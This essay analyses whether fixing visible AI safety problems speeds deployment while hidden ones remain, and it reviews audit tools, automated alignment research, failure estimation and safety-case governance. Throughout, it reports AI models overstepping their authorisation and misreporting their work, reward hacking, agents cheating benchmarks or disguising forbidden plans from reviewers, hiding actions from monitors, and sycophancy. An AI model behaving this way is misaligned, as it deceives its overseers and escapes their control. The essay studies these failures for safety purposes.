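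Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the cause of the problem, use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, and build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model. This training could remove the misalignment from one kind of test but leave much of it in another, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found when they trained their own model further.

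OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December 2026. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, it had the lowest rate of reward hacking of any model, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Evaluation awareness alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the result is more credible because an outside company ran the tests. However, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorisation and misreporting its work, and a model can do both without exploiting a scoring system. To find out whether OpenAI has fixed those faults, testers would have to compare what GPT-6.2 Astra reports with what it did, preferably in real use.

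## Does solving the visible problems make the hidden ones more dangerous?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its authorisation and misreported its work. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If OpenAI fixed both faults, its customers are better off. But those faults had kept the model off the market, and researchers could have used a longer delay to look for faults that no test had found.

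Wei Dai makes a general argument of this kind in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while problems they can see remain unsolved.
2. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

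Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and may make one more likely. He thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution before deploying AI. He ranks this above trying to solve hidden problems directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders don't understand. In a reply under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, he asks for more philosophers to help explain hidden problems.

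When readers asked for examples, Dai answered that the visible problems most likely to hold up a release are "wokeness" at Elon Musk's company xAI and, at most other companies, a model that says it wants humanity extinct or helps terrorists build a bioweapon. He had left hidden problems out of the post because most readers would dismiss any example as unreal. He later published a list of hidden problems, many of them philosophical. His argument would apply equally to a chatbot that falsely reports finishing a task once in a million conversations.

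### Two years on a toy timeline

Suppose researchers are equally likely to solve a hidden problem at any time in the next 20 years. If leaders deploy in year 10, there is a 50% chance that the problem is still unsolved. If a safety team fixes the visible problems sooner, so leaders deploy in year 8, the chance is 60%, and the team's work has added ten percentage points to the risk. But if leaders would have deployed in year 8 regardless, the chance is 60% either way, and work on visible problems doesn't add to this risk.

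Real leaders are probably somewhere in between. Let w be the chance that, without the team's work, they would wait until year 10, by which time someone else has fixed the visible problem. Otherwise they deploy in year 8 with that problem unsolved. Let h be how many times as harmful the hidden problem would be as the visible one. The team's work does more harm than good if

0.1 × w × h > 1 − w

| Harm from the hidden problem, compared with the visible one | How likely leaders must be to wait before visible work does net harm |
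|---|---|
| Equal | More than 91% |
| 10 times as great | More than 50% |
| 100 times as great | More than 9% |

Someone comparing extinction with offensive language could go well beyond the bottom row. But help with a bioweapon is also a visible problem, and it belongs much nearer the top. One commenter wrote that Dai's post had made them care slightly less about preventing AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. On these numbers, caring less about preventing such attacks would be a mistake unless leaders nearly always wait or the hidden problem is far worse than an attack of this kind.

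Dai's remedy depends on the same assumption about leaders. Suppose the visible problems are solved by year 8 and someone then makes the hidden one visible. If leaders are certain to wait until researchers solve it, the 60% risk disappears. If there is only a 25% chance that they will wait, the risk falls to 45%. If they never wait, the risk stays at 60%, unless the publicity attracts more researchers to the problem.

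The remedy also gets harder if there are many hidden problems. Dai thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, focuses too much on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. A breakthrough on that danger would leave the public with no reason to hold back from building superhuman AI while other dangers remained.

### Do leaders wait?

Many of Dai's commenters doubted his premise. One called it the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected that competition would push companies to deploy even a system with a demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophe.

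A more specific objection concerned the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because the document describing how its models should behave was mediocre. If Carlsmith stayed away, the commenter argued, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast.

Dai responded to such doubts by restricting the argument to safety problems that are likely to hold up deployment. This version is easier to defend but harder to use, because a researcher choosing a project must now predict which problems will stop a release, and how well leaders understand a problem is only a rough guide to that.

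The events of 2026 suggest that leaders wait for some visible problems and not for others. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The later release of GPT-6.2 closely fits the order of events in Dai's argument. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to move forward. That confidence is valuable if the requirements catch hidden faults, but dangerous if they don't.

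OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed training on 1 October after cutting off internet access and fixing flaws that its own agents had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI therefore resumed training when it was satisfied, which is a weaker condition than having no serious problems left.

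Anthropic's leaders, on the other hand, released Mythos 5.2 in November despite a problem they could see. The company acknowledged that the model's behaviour in real use was harder to predict because the model often suspected that it was being tested.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. This counts against the idea that only a visible fault can hold a company back. While WPXI describes a delay in training, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had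 kept releasing models in recent months. Dai's argument is mainly about deployment, so the delay in training is less direct evidence than a halt to releases would be.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it was pausing the release of its next model, which is evidence against commenters who think markets make waiting impossible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism of the company from AI safety advocates, so it was under pressure from them as well as from the market. A single day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have expected worse, but the rise suggests that a short delay need not be commercially ruinous.

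But the delays were all short. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the toy timeline, where each year adds five percentage points to the chance of a solution, six weeks adds about 0.6 points and two months about 0.8. A safety team that makes such a delay unnecessary therefore does little harm through lost time. The effect would be four times as large if researchers could expect to solve the problem within 5 years instead of 20.

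Time also helps only if somebody uses it on hidden problems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those security issues were visible problems, since the company could count them. The additional alignment and monitoring staff could work on hidden problems or visible ones, depending on whether they look for unfamiliar misbehaviour or try to improve existing scores.

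Leaders may also think that waiting is dangerous. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. Pachocki adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". An executive who accepts his argument might deploy a model with known faults because not having it seemed worse. In the toy case, that executive has a low w, so fixing the known faults is clearly worthwhile.

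One of Anthropic's new rules avoids Dai's problem. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Because the wait is fixed, nobody can shorten it by correcting a visible fault.

### Visible problems as preparation for hidden ones

Dai also discusses an objection from Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. As Dai summarises Christiano's position, solving a less visible problem can require solving more visible ones first. Researchers who want to align systems too capable for people to supervise may first have to learn to align current models.

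Christiano gives his own reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Several proposals for supervising more capable systems, including debate, use the same technical ingredients as RLHF, especially learning from expensive human judgements. Researchers also learn more about how RLHF will fail by building it and watching than by arguing about it for years. And most people are unmoved by a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built a system that displays it. This last reason is close to Dai's recommendation, since the work on a visible problem is meant to make a hidden one visible.

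On the toy timeline, the benefit doesn't have to be large to offset earlier deployment. Suppose what the team learns from the visible problems speeds up work on the hidden one by a quarter, so that researchers are equally likely to solve it at any time in the next 16 years instead of 20. Deployment in year 8 then leaves a 50% chance that the hidden problem is unsolved, the same as deployment in year 10 without the visible work.

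Dai replies by asking whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Experience with RLHF may well contribute nothing to a puzzle in moral philosophy, but Christiano's objection is stronger for misbehaviour in AI agents. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had seen in its long-running model, and it could not have done so if it had refused to work on that model's visible faults.

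Christiano also thinks that most effective safety work will happen once researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because only then can they study realistic deception and reward hacking. He uses this to argue against slowing AI down early, since he expects an early slowdown to lead to faster and more abrupt progress later. But the same view makes a delay just before deployment more valuable, because researchers would spend it with the most capable model available. The toy timeline treats every year alike, but if Christiano is right, the two years before deployment are worth more than ten percentage points.

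The line between visible and hidden problems is also less sharp than the numbered argument implies. Dai warns that work on a hidden problem can turn from helpful to harmful once that problem becomes visible while others remain hidden, and he wants organisations to change direction then. A commenter objected that this makes sense only if a problem becomes visible all at once, because when leaders half understand a problem, trying to solve it is often a good way to explain it to them. Another commenter pointed out that experiments are easiest on problems researchers can already demonstrate, so researchers who left a problem once it was visible would leave just as progress became possible.

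Work on a visible problem can even delay deployment. If attackers keep defeating every new safeguard against jailbreaks, the case for caution grows stronger. Dai's argument therefore applies much more to fixing visible faults than to finding them.

### Fixes that conceal faults

The first commenter in Dai's thread made a different argument, which doesn't depend on when leaders deploy. The commenter wasn't very worried about false confidence, but thought that the way people solve visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

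Suppose that among a model's next 100 answers, ten would contain an error that raters notice and five an error that they miss. RLHF then trains the model to avoid low ratings. The model stops making six of the ten noticeable errors but replaces the other four with errors that raters miss, so the raters now see none. The total has fallen from 15 to nine, but the number of hidden errors has risen from five to nine. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each hidden error does when nobody is watching for it.

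The forum post *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* (2024) argues that RLHF covers up misalignment and advances AI. Christiano accepts that some bad outputs look fine, but denies that RLHF prevents people from studying them. Developers can still train a model without RLHF, or train it with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He also thinks that without RLHF, developers would have tried other superficial fixes rather than looked for deeper solutions.

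There is good evidence that a fix can make misalignment harder to find. For example, the safety training that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model removed misalignment from chat-like tests but much less of it from some agentic ones. But the model did no worse in the agentic tests than before, so this is evidence that the training hid misalignment rather than increased it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is closer to what the commenter had in mind, because rewarding users' approval seems to have made the model more sycophantic. Users noticed within days, though, so the problem didn't stay hidden.

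RLHF may also have brought powerful AI forward by making it more useful, which could happen even if leaders never wait for safety. Christiano argued in his post that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time. One commenter disagreed, estimating that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment and attributing most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily use, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language-model training from 2017 to 2020 had shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days, though neither his estimate nor the commenter's was based on measurement.

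### When scores improve by themselves

Visible problems can also seem to go away without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined measure of their general ability. Many safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training, so they warn against presenting general progress as safety progress.

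This weakens Dai's case against safety researchers. If a score would have reached the required level by year 8 anyway, the team that worked on it didn't bring deployment forward. But the hidden problems are no less worrying, because leaders who wait for good scores will still deploy in year 8, when ordinary progress in AI has produced those scores.

An improvement in a safety score can be real even if the score correlates with general ability. A more capable model that makes fewer medical errors is safer for patients, whatever caused the change. But leaders make a mistake when they treat the score as evidence about a fault that doesn't shrink as models become more capable.

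The faults that held up a release in 2026 did not go away as the model became more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but also more deceptive. Scale alone is therefore less likely to get a model past a release test for honesty than past many of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, and the team that gets a model past that test probably brings deployment forward. Dai's argument applies best to this kind of work, which few people would want a company to skip.

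## Can better measurements bring hidden problems into view?

Dai's remedy for hidden problems is to make them visible, and the obvious way to do that for misalignment is to build a test. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to write scenarios, build software for the tested model to use, and read the transcripts. AI models can now do most of this work, but they are less good at deciding what to look for.

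### How an automated audit works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that uses two AI models to test a third, the target. An audit has four steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation in a few sentences. In one, the target reviews a complex hospital case and finds a memo saying that managers will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The target can also switch off the software that monitors it.
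2. An auditor model acts out the situation. It writes the user's messages and invents the output of any software the target tries to use. If the target refuses to go along, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on 36 scales. Some are specific, such as deceiving the user, while others are catch-alls for anything worrying.
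4. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise the seeds.

Anthropic's researchers ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates the researchers found concerning, most often in extreme scenarios. The researchers also noticed that models sometimes reported a fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. They then wrote versions in which the employer did something harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean, and models sometimes reported that too.

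*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and AI agents work out what the description covers, invent scenarios, and act them out with the model being tested. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score 7 or more. The team built tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation, in a few days and ran them on 16 models.

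Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible. The filter and edits to the old seeds together cut Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the filter also made the opportunities to misbehave appear later and among more mundane material, and some models didn't notice them. A model could therefore get a better score because it had missed an opportunity to misbehave.

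Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. According to Anthropic, Petri 3.0 incorporates Bloom and has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model inside the software that surrounds it in real use.

### Checking the judge

An audit's results depend on how accurately its judge scores the transcripts. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means both put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next at 0.75. The team had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved the models' results. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so there were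 only three or four for each.

In another check, the team told copies of Claude models to show one of ten quirks and tested whether Bloom could distinguish them from ordinary copies. Bloom succeeded for nine of the quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour that a model shows openly. Sheshadri and colleagues found with AuditBench that models trained to deny their quirks are harder to catch.

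The result also depends on which model plays the user. For the quirk of becoming more and more peppy, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when other models did. A low score can therefore mean that the model playing the user was poor at drawing out the quirk.

Judge models may also be too lenient towards models from their own developer. Anthropic found that GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower misalignment scores than other judges did. Petri 2.0 used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which should reduce this bias but may not remove blind spots that all three share. Suppose each judge misses 20% of bad transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss less than 1% of the bad transcripts. If they all miss the same ones, 20% will still go undetected. Comparing the judges' scores with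 human scores won't reveal this if people miss those transcripts too.

### Which hidden problems the tools reach

Petri can help find rare failures by creating the situations that trigger them. If a chatbot misreports its work only when a spreadsheet contains a broken formula, the auditor can supply a hundred such spreadsheets. But a person has to think of broken spreadsheets first, since Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

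| Tool | Rare failures | Failures over long tasks | Failures with no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | If someone guesses what triggers them | Only those that a short simulation can reproduce | Some, because the judge has catch-all scales |
| Bloom | If they are common in the scenarios it invents | Only those that a short simulation can reproduce | Once someone can describe the behaviour |
| Petri 3.0 with Dish | As for Petri | Slightly better, because the setting is more realistic | As for Petri |

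Bloom's published tests used 300 conversations for each model and behaviour. By the rule of three, finding no instances of a behaviour would at best rule out rates above about 1% in those scenarios. These tools would do little to expose deliberately second-rate safety experiments, which a judge model can't easily recognise either.

### Ten failures that already had tests

Once a problem has a test, AI agents can also work on fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents ten problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

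For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. It then shared the result with the others and tried again.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. They took the geometric mean of these figures, which penalises uneven progress. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method that closes half of each scores 50%, and one that makes no progress on even one of them scores zero.

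On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always improved the results of Petri audits.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human one, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. But the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each score, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it did. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

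Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960 at about $4 an hour each, excluding the hardware for training. One person's eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues could automate this work because all ten problems already had public benchmarks. They write that without benchmarks the agents would have "nothing to hill-climb against". They also expect slower progress on failures that emerge only over days of work, because each experiment would take so long. This makes their agents least useful for misalignment that is hard to measure.

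Cheap automated research could widen the gap between legible and illegible problems. If Dai is right, it could also lead companies to deploy sooner, because the legible problems would be solved faster. But it makes a new test more valuable, since agents can start working on a problem as soon as there is a test for it, and it gives human researchers time to build one. Which effect is larger depends on how companies use the time they save.

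Companies could instead have agents work on the unmeasured problems directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is risky even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, and a company could become confident that it had aligned a model when it hadn't.

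### Estimating what nobody has found

Developers can also estimate how much they have yet to discover. Suppose a company has collected 200 failures from real use and sorted them into types, 12 of which have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

types seen exactly once / all failures observed = 12/200 = 6%

If we set aside one of the 200 failures at random, there is a 12 in 200 chance that its type is missing from the other 199, because only 12 types appeared exactly once. The next failure has nearly the same chance of being a new type, which is why the method works. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

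In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to software testing, which he compares to an ecologist's search for new species in a rainforest. He ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, on image software that many web browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the program had taken 447 paths through its code exactly once each, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was about 0.8 in a million.

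The program never crashed. Because a crash would have counted as new behaviour, Böhme treats the Good–Turing figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a crash. But if the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a stricter limit of about 2 in 100 million. Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether a search is still finding new things.

Suppose the company with 200 failures runs a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day and fails in one of every 10,000. That makes 1,000 failures a day, of which about 60 would be of types the company has never recorded. A related formula from ecology estimates how many such types there are. If six types have appeared exactly twice, the number still unseen is about

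12² / (2 × 6) = 12

These figures are rough. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than one divided by the number of observations, but with 200 failures this allows a typical error of up to seven percentage points. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the 60 failures could all be trivial or could include a disaster.

The calculation also assumes that observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) specifies. A new model version breaks this assumption, and so does a red-teamer who changes tactics after each success. Böhme's fuzzer also adapted as it ran, but he found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs.

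Repeated reports can also distort the estimate. If one user reports the same strange failure three times, that type of failure no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimate falls even though the company has learned nothing about other failures. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* suggests that a similar problem may cause errors in Good–Turing estimates of word sequences, because language is "clumpy". Counting each user only once per type of failure would help. But outsiders still couldn't get a sound estimate from OpenAI's published Misalignment Reports, because senior staff choose which cases to include.

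Most importantly, the estimate covers only what the search could have caught. Böhme points out that a net may not trap species smaller than its mesh. Similarly, if a monitor can't detect deliberately mediocre work, that failure never appears in the company's records, even as a type seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate could fall to zero while such work continued every day.

### Sycophancy after the GPT-4o update

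Several new tests for sycophancy appeared after OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Chen and colleagues cite two from May 2025. ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, measures what they call social sycophancy, and a test by Hong and colleagues measures sycophancy in multi-turn dialogues. Both teams had probably started before the update. In October, Petri included a scale for how much a model encourages users' delusions, and in December, Gupta and colleagues published rates of "delusional sycophancy" for 16 models. By August 2026, sycophancy was one of the problems Chen and colleagues could assign to automated researchers.

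Some scores have improved in simulated conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 encouraged delusions much less often in Petri's tests, and Petri 2.0 found that newer models generally did better on most scales. These results don't establish that behaviour in real use has improved as much. To find out whether real users get less flattery, a company would have to apply the same judge to random samples of their conversations from before and after a change, and allow for differences in what people asked.

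The automated-researcher study gives two reasons for caution. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap to a perfect result, so most of the measured problem remained. In another run, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method matched or beat the usual one on the sycophancy benchmarks but did worse in Petri's longer conversations, which are somewhat closer to real use.

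A test may also cover only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. That definition leaves out some of what the GPT-4o update did, such as fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. A model that refuses to agree that the earth is flat could still praise a user's reckless plan to quit a job.

### When a new test becomes the target

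Every new test gives developers something else to optimise. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the researchers used several. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format in its training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it might have missed tricks that the agents wouldn't have recognised as cheating.

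In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, close to the released version's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that score, so the seven-point gap probably understates how much the early and released versions differ in behaviour outside the audit.

Bloom generates new scenarios each time, which makes it harder to train a model on the test, though developers could still train one to score well with the judge. The changing scenarios also make results harder to compare, so Meridian Labs asks users of *Petri Bloom*, its newer version of Bloom, to cite the full configuration with any result.

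Checks by outsiders would help, but they seem uncommon. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. Only one person classified the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

A good new test can also draw people away from problems that still lack one. Suppose the team in the staff-week example faces two hidden problems, A and B, each twice as important as the visible one. At first, managers give work on either hidden problem a quarter of the credit it deserves. Then someone builds a test for A, and work on A gets full credit.

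| Division of 100 weeks (rounded) | Visible problem | Hidden problem A | Hidden problem B | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test for A | 67 | 17 | 17 | 24.5 |
| After the test for A | 19 | 76 | 5 | 26.2 |
| Best possible | 11 | 44 | 44 | 30.0 |

The test makes the team more useful overall, but work on B falls by more than two-thirds. If B were three times as important as the visible problem and got no more credit than before, the team would achieve slightly less with the test than without it. At B's original importance, the team could raise the benefit to 28.6 by still spending 17 weeks on B and dividing only the remaining time according to credit.

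## Can organisations act on risks they cannot measure?

Assigning staff to a problem that has no test achieves little if nobody has to act on what they find. The New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They sent these warnings months before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards.

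Executives could have counted the test runs that had no monitor, so a missing metric doesn't explain this response. The problem was that no procedure required anyone to investigate the employees' warning or justify ignoring it.

### Publishing what a test left out

The easiest remedy is for testers to publish a list of what they didn't test. Yu and colleagues recommend documenting, for every safety benchmark, which risks it covers, which it excludes, and what it assumes about how people will use the model. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (34%) include something like this. If a jailbreak benchmark's documentation lists manipulation over several messages as excluded, a developer knows not to treat a good score as evidence about it.

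Alignment papers seem to do better. Navaie found in a pilot study that nine of ten papers discussed their limitations substantively. But his criteria were deliberately lenient, and a separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured lists of uncertainties or numerical estimates of the remaining risk.

Neither count shows whether such statements change anyone's decisions. The statements probably help most when they rule out a particular use. A customer can act on "We tested no runs longer than eight hours, so these results don't support leaving the agent unattended overnight." "Unknown failures may remain" is less useful because it is true of every model. A published list also omits any blind spot its writers haven't noticed.

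### Safety cases with a written dissent

In a safety case, a developer has to argue that a system is safe enough instead of just reporting test results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for decisions about developing and releasing advanced models.

The argument has a main claim, supporting claims and evidence for each, which helps reviewers see where it is weak. The research organisation Apollo Research, for example, is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models:

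- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about staff use depends heavily on the claim about monitors. If monitors can't detect subversion, a record showing no attempts is weak evidence that there were none. A table of four good results would not show this dependence, but an organisation can explain it in a safety case and note that the doubt is unresolved.

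In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The most relevant proposal for unmeasured risks is a dissent report, which 卜 describes in the Chinese press account *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. If anyone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

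The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not release or internal use. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. As an example, it said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A stronger sign that the process works for unmeasured risks would be OpenAI stopping a run because of a dissent report when no score was bad.

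### Who can say no

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch. Its September guidelines give each reviewer a veto over training runs, which could be used in the same way. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the company was already implementing the recommendations.

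An individual veto catches more faults than a majority vote, but it also causes more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 planned releases have a serious fault, and each of three reviewers objects to 40% of the faulty releases and 10% of the sound ones. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Rule | Faulty releases stopped, out of 10 | Sound releases stopped, out of 90 |
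|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can stop a release | 7.8 | 24.4 |
| Two of the three must object | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Senior colleagues at one company are unlikely to judge independently of each other, since they hear the same arguments and want the same product to succeed. The guidelines also hold research leaders accountable, in their performance reviews, for the safety cases of the runs they lead. This gives them a reason to be careful, but a head of research may end up reviewing a run they are responsible for.

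If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, OpenAI's guidelines instead call for the run to pause automatically, so a busy or reluctant manager can't keep it going by doing nothing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that another precaution, the company's tighter security standards, had already caused significant costs and delays to its research. The automatic pause depends on a monitor raising an alert, so a tester's unease alone wouldn't trigger it.

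### Reserving time to look for surprises

Red-teamers and researchers can look for failures without a list of what to expect, but managers tend to move them to more urgent work unless someone protects their time. Yu and colleagues call for sustained investment in open-ended methods, including programs that keep rewriting test prompts, groups of interacting agents, and a channel for outsiders to submit new failures and get credit for them.

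OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to escape their restrictions. This can reveal unexpected routes to the internet, but OpenAI has already decided what counts as a failure. It has also arranged a more open-ended search, in which METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI wants its outside assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

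Earlier work suggests that such searches can find real weaknesses. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. But a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. A manager who judges the team by its discoveries each quarter will be tempted to cut it after a quarter with none. Fixing the budget for a year or more reduces that temptation.

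### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its pilots, but the warning hadn't reached pilots at TWA.

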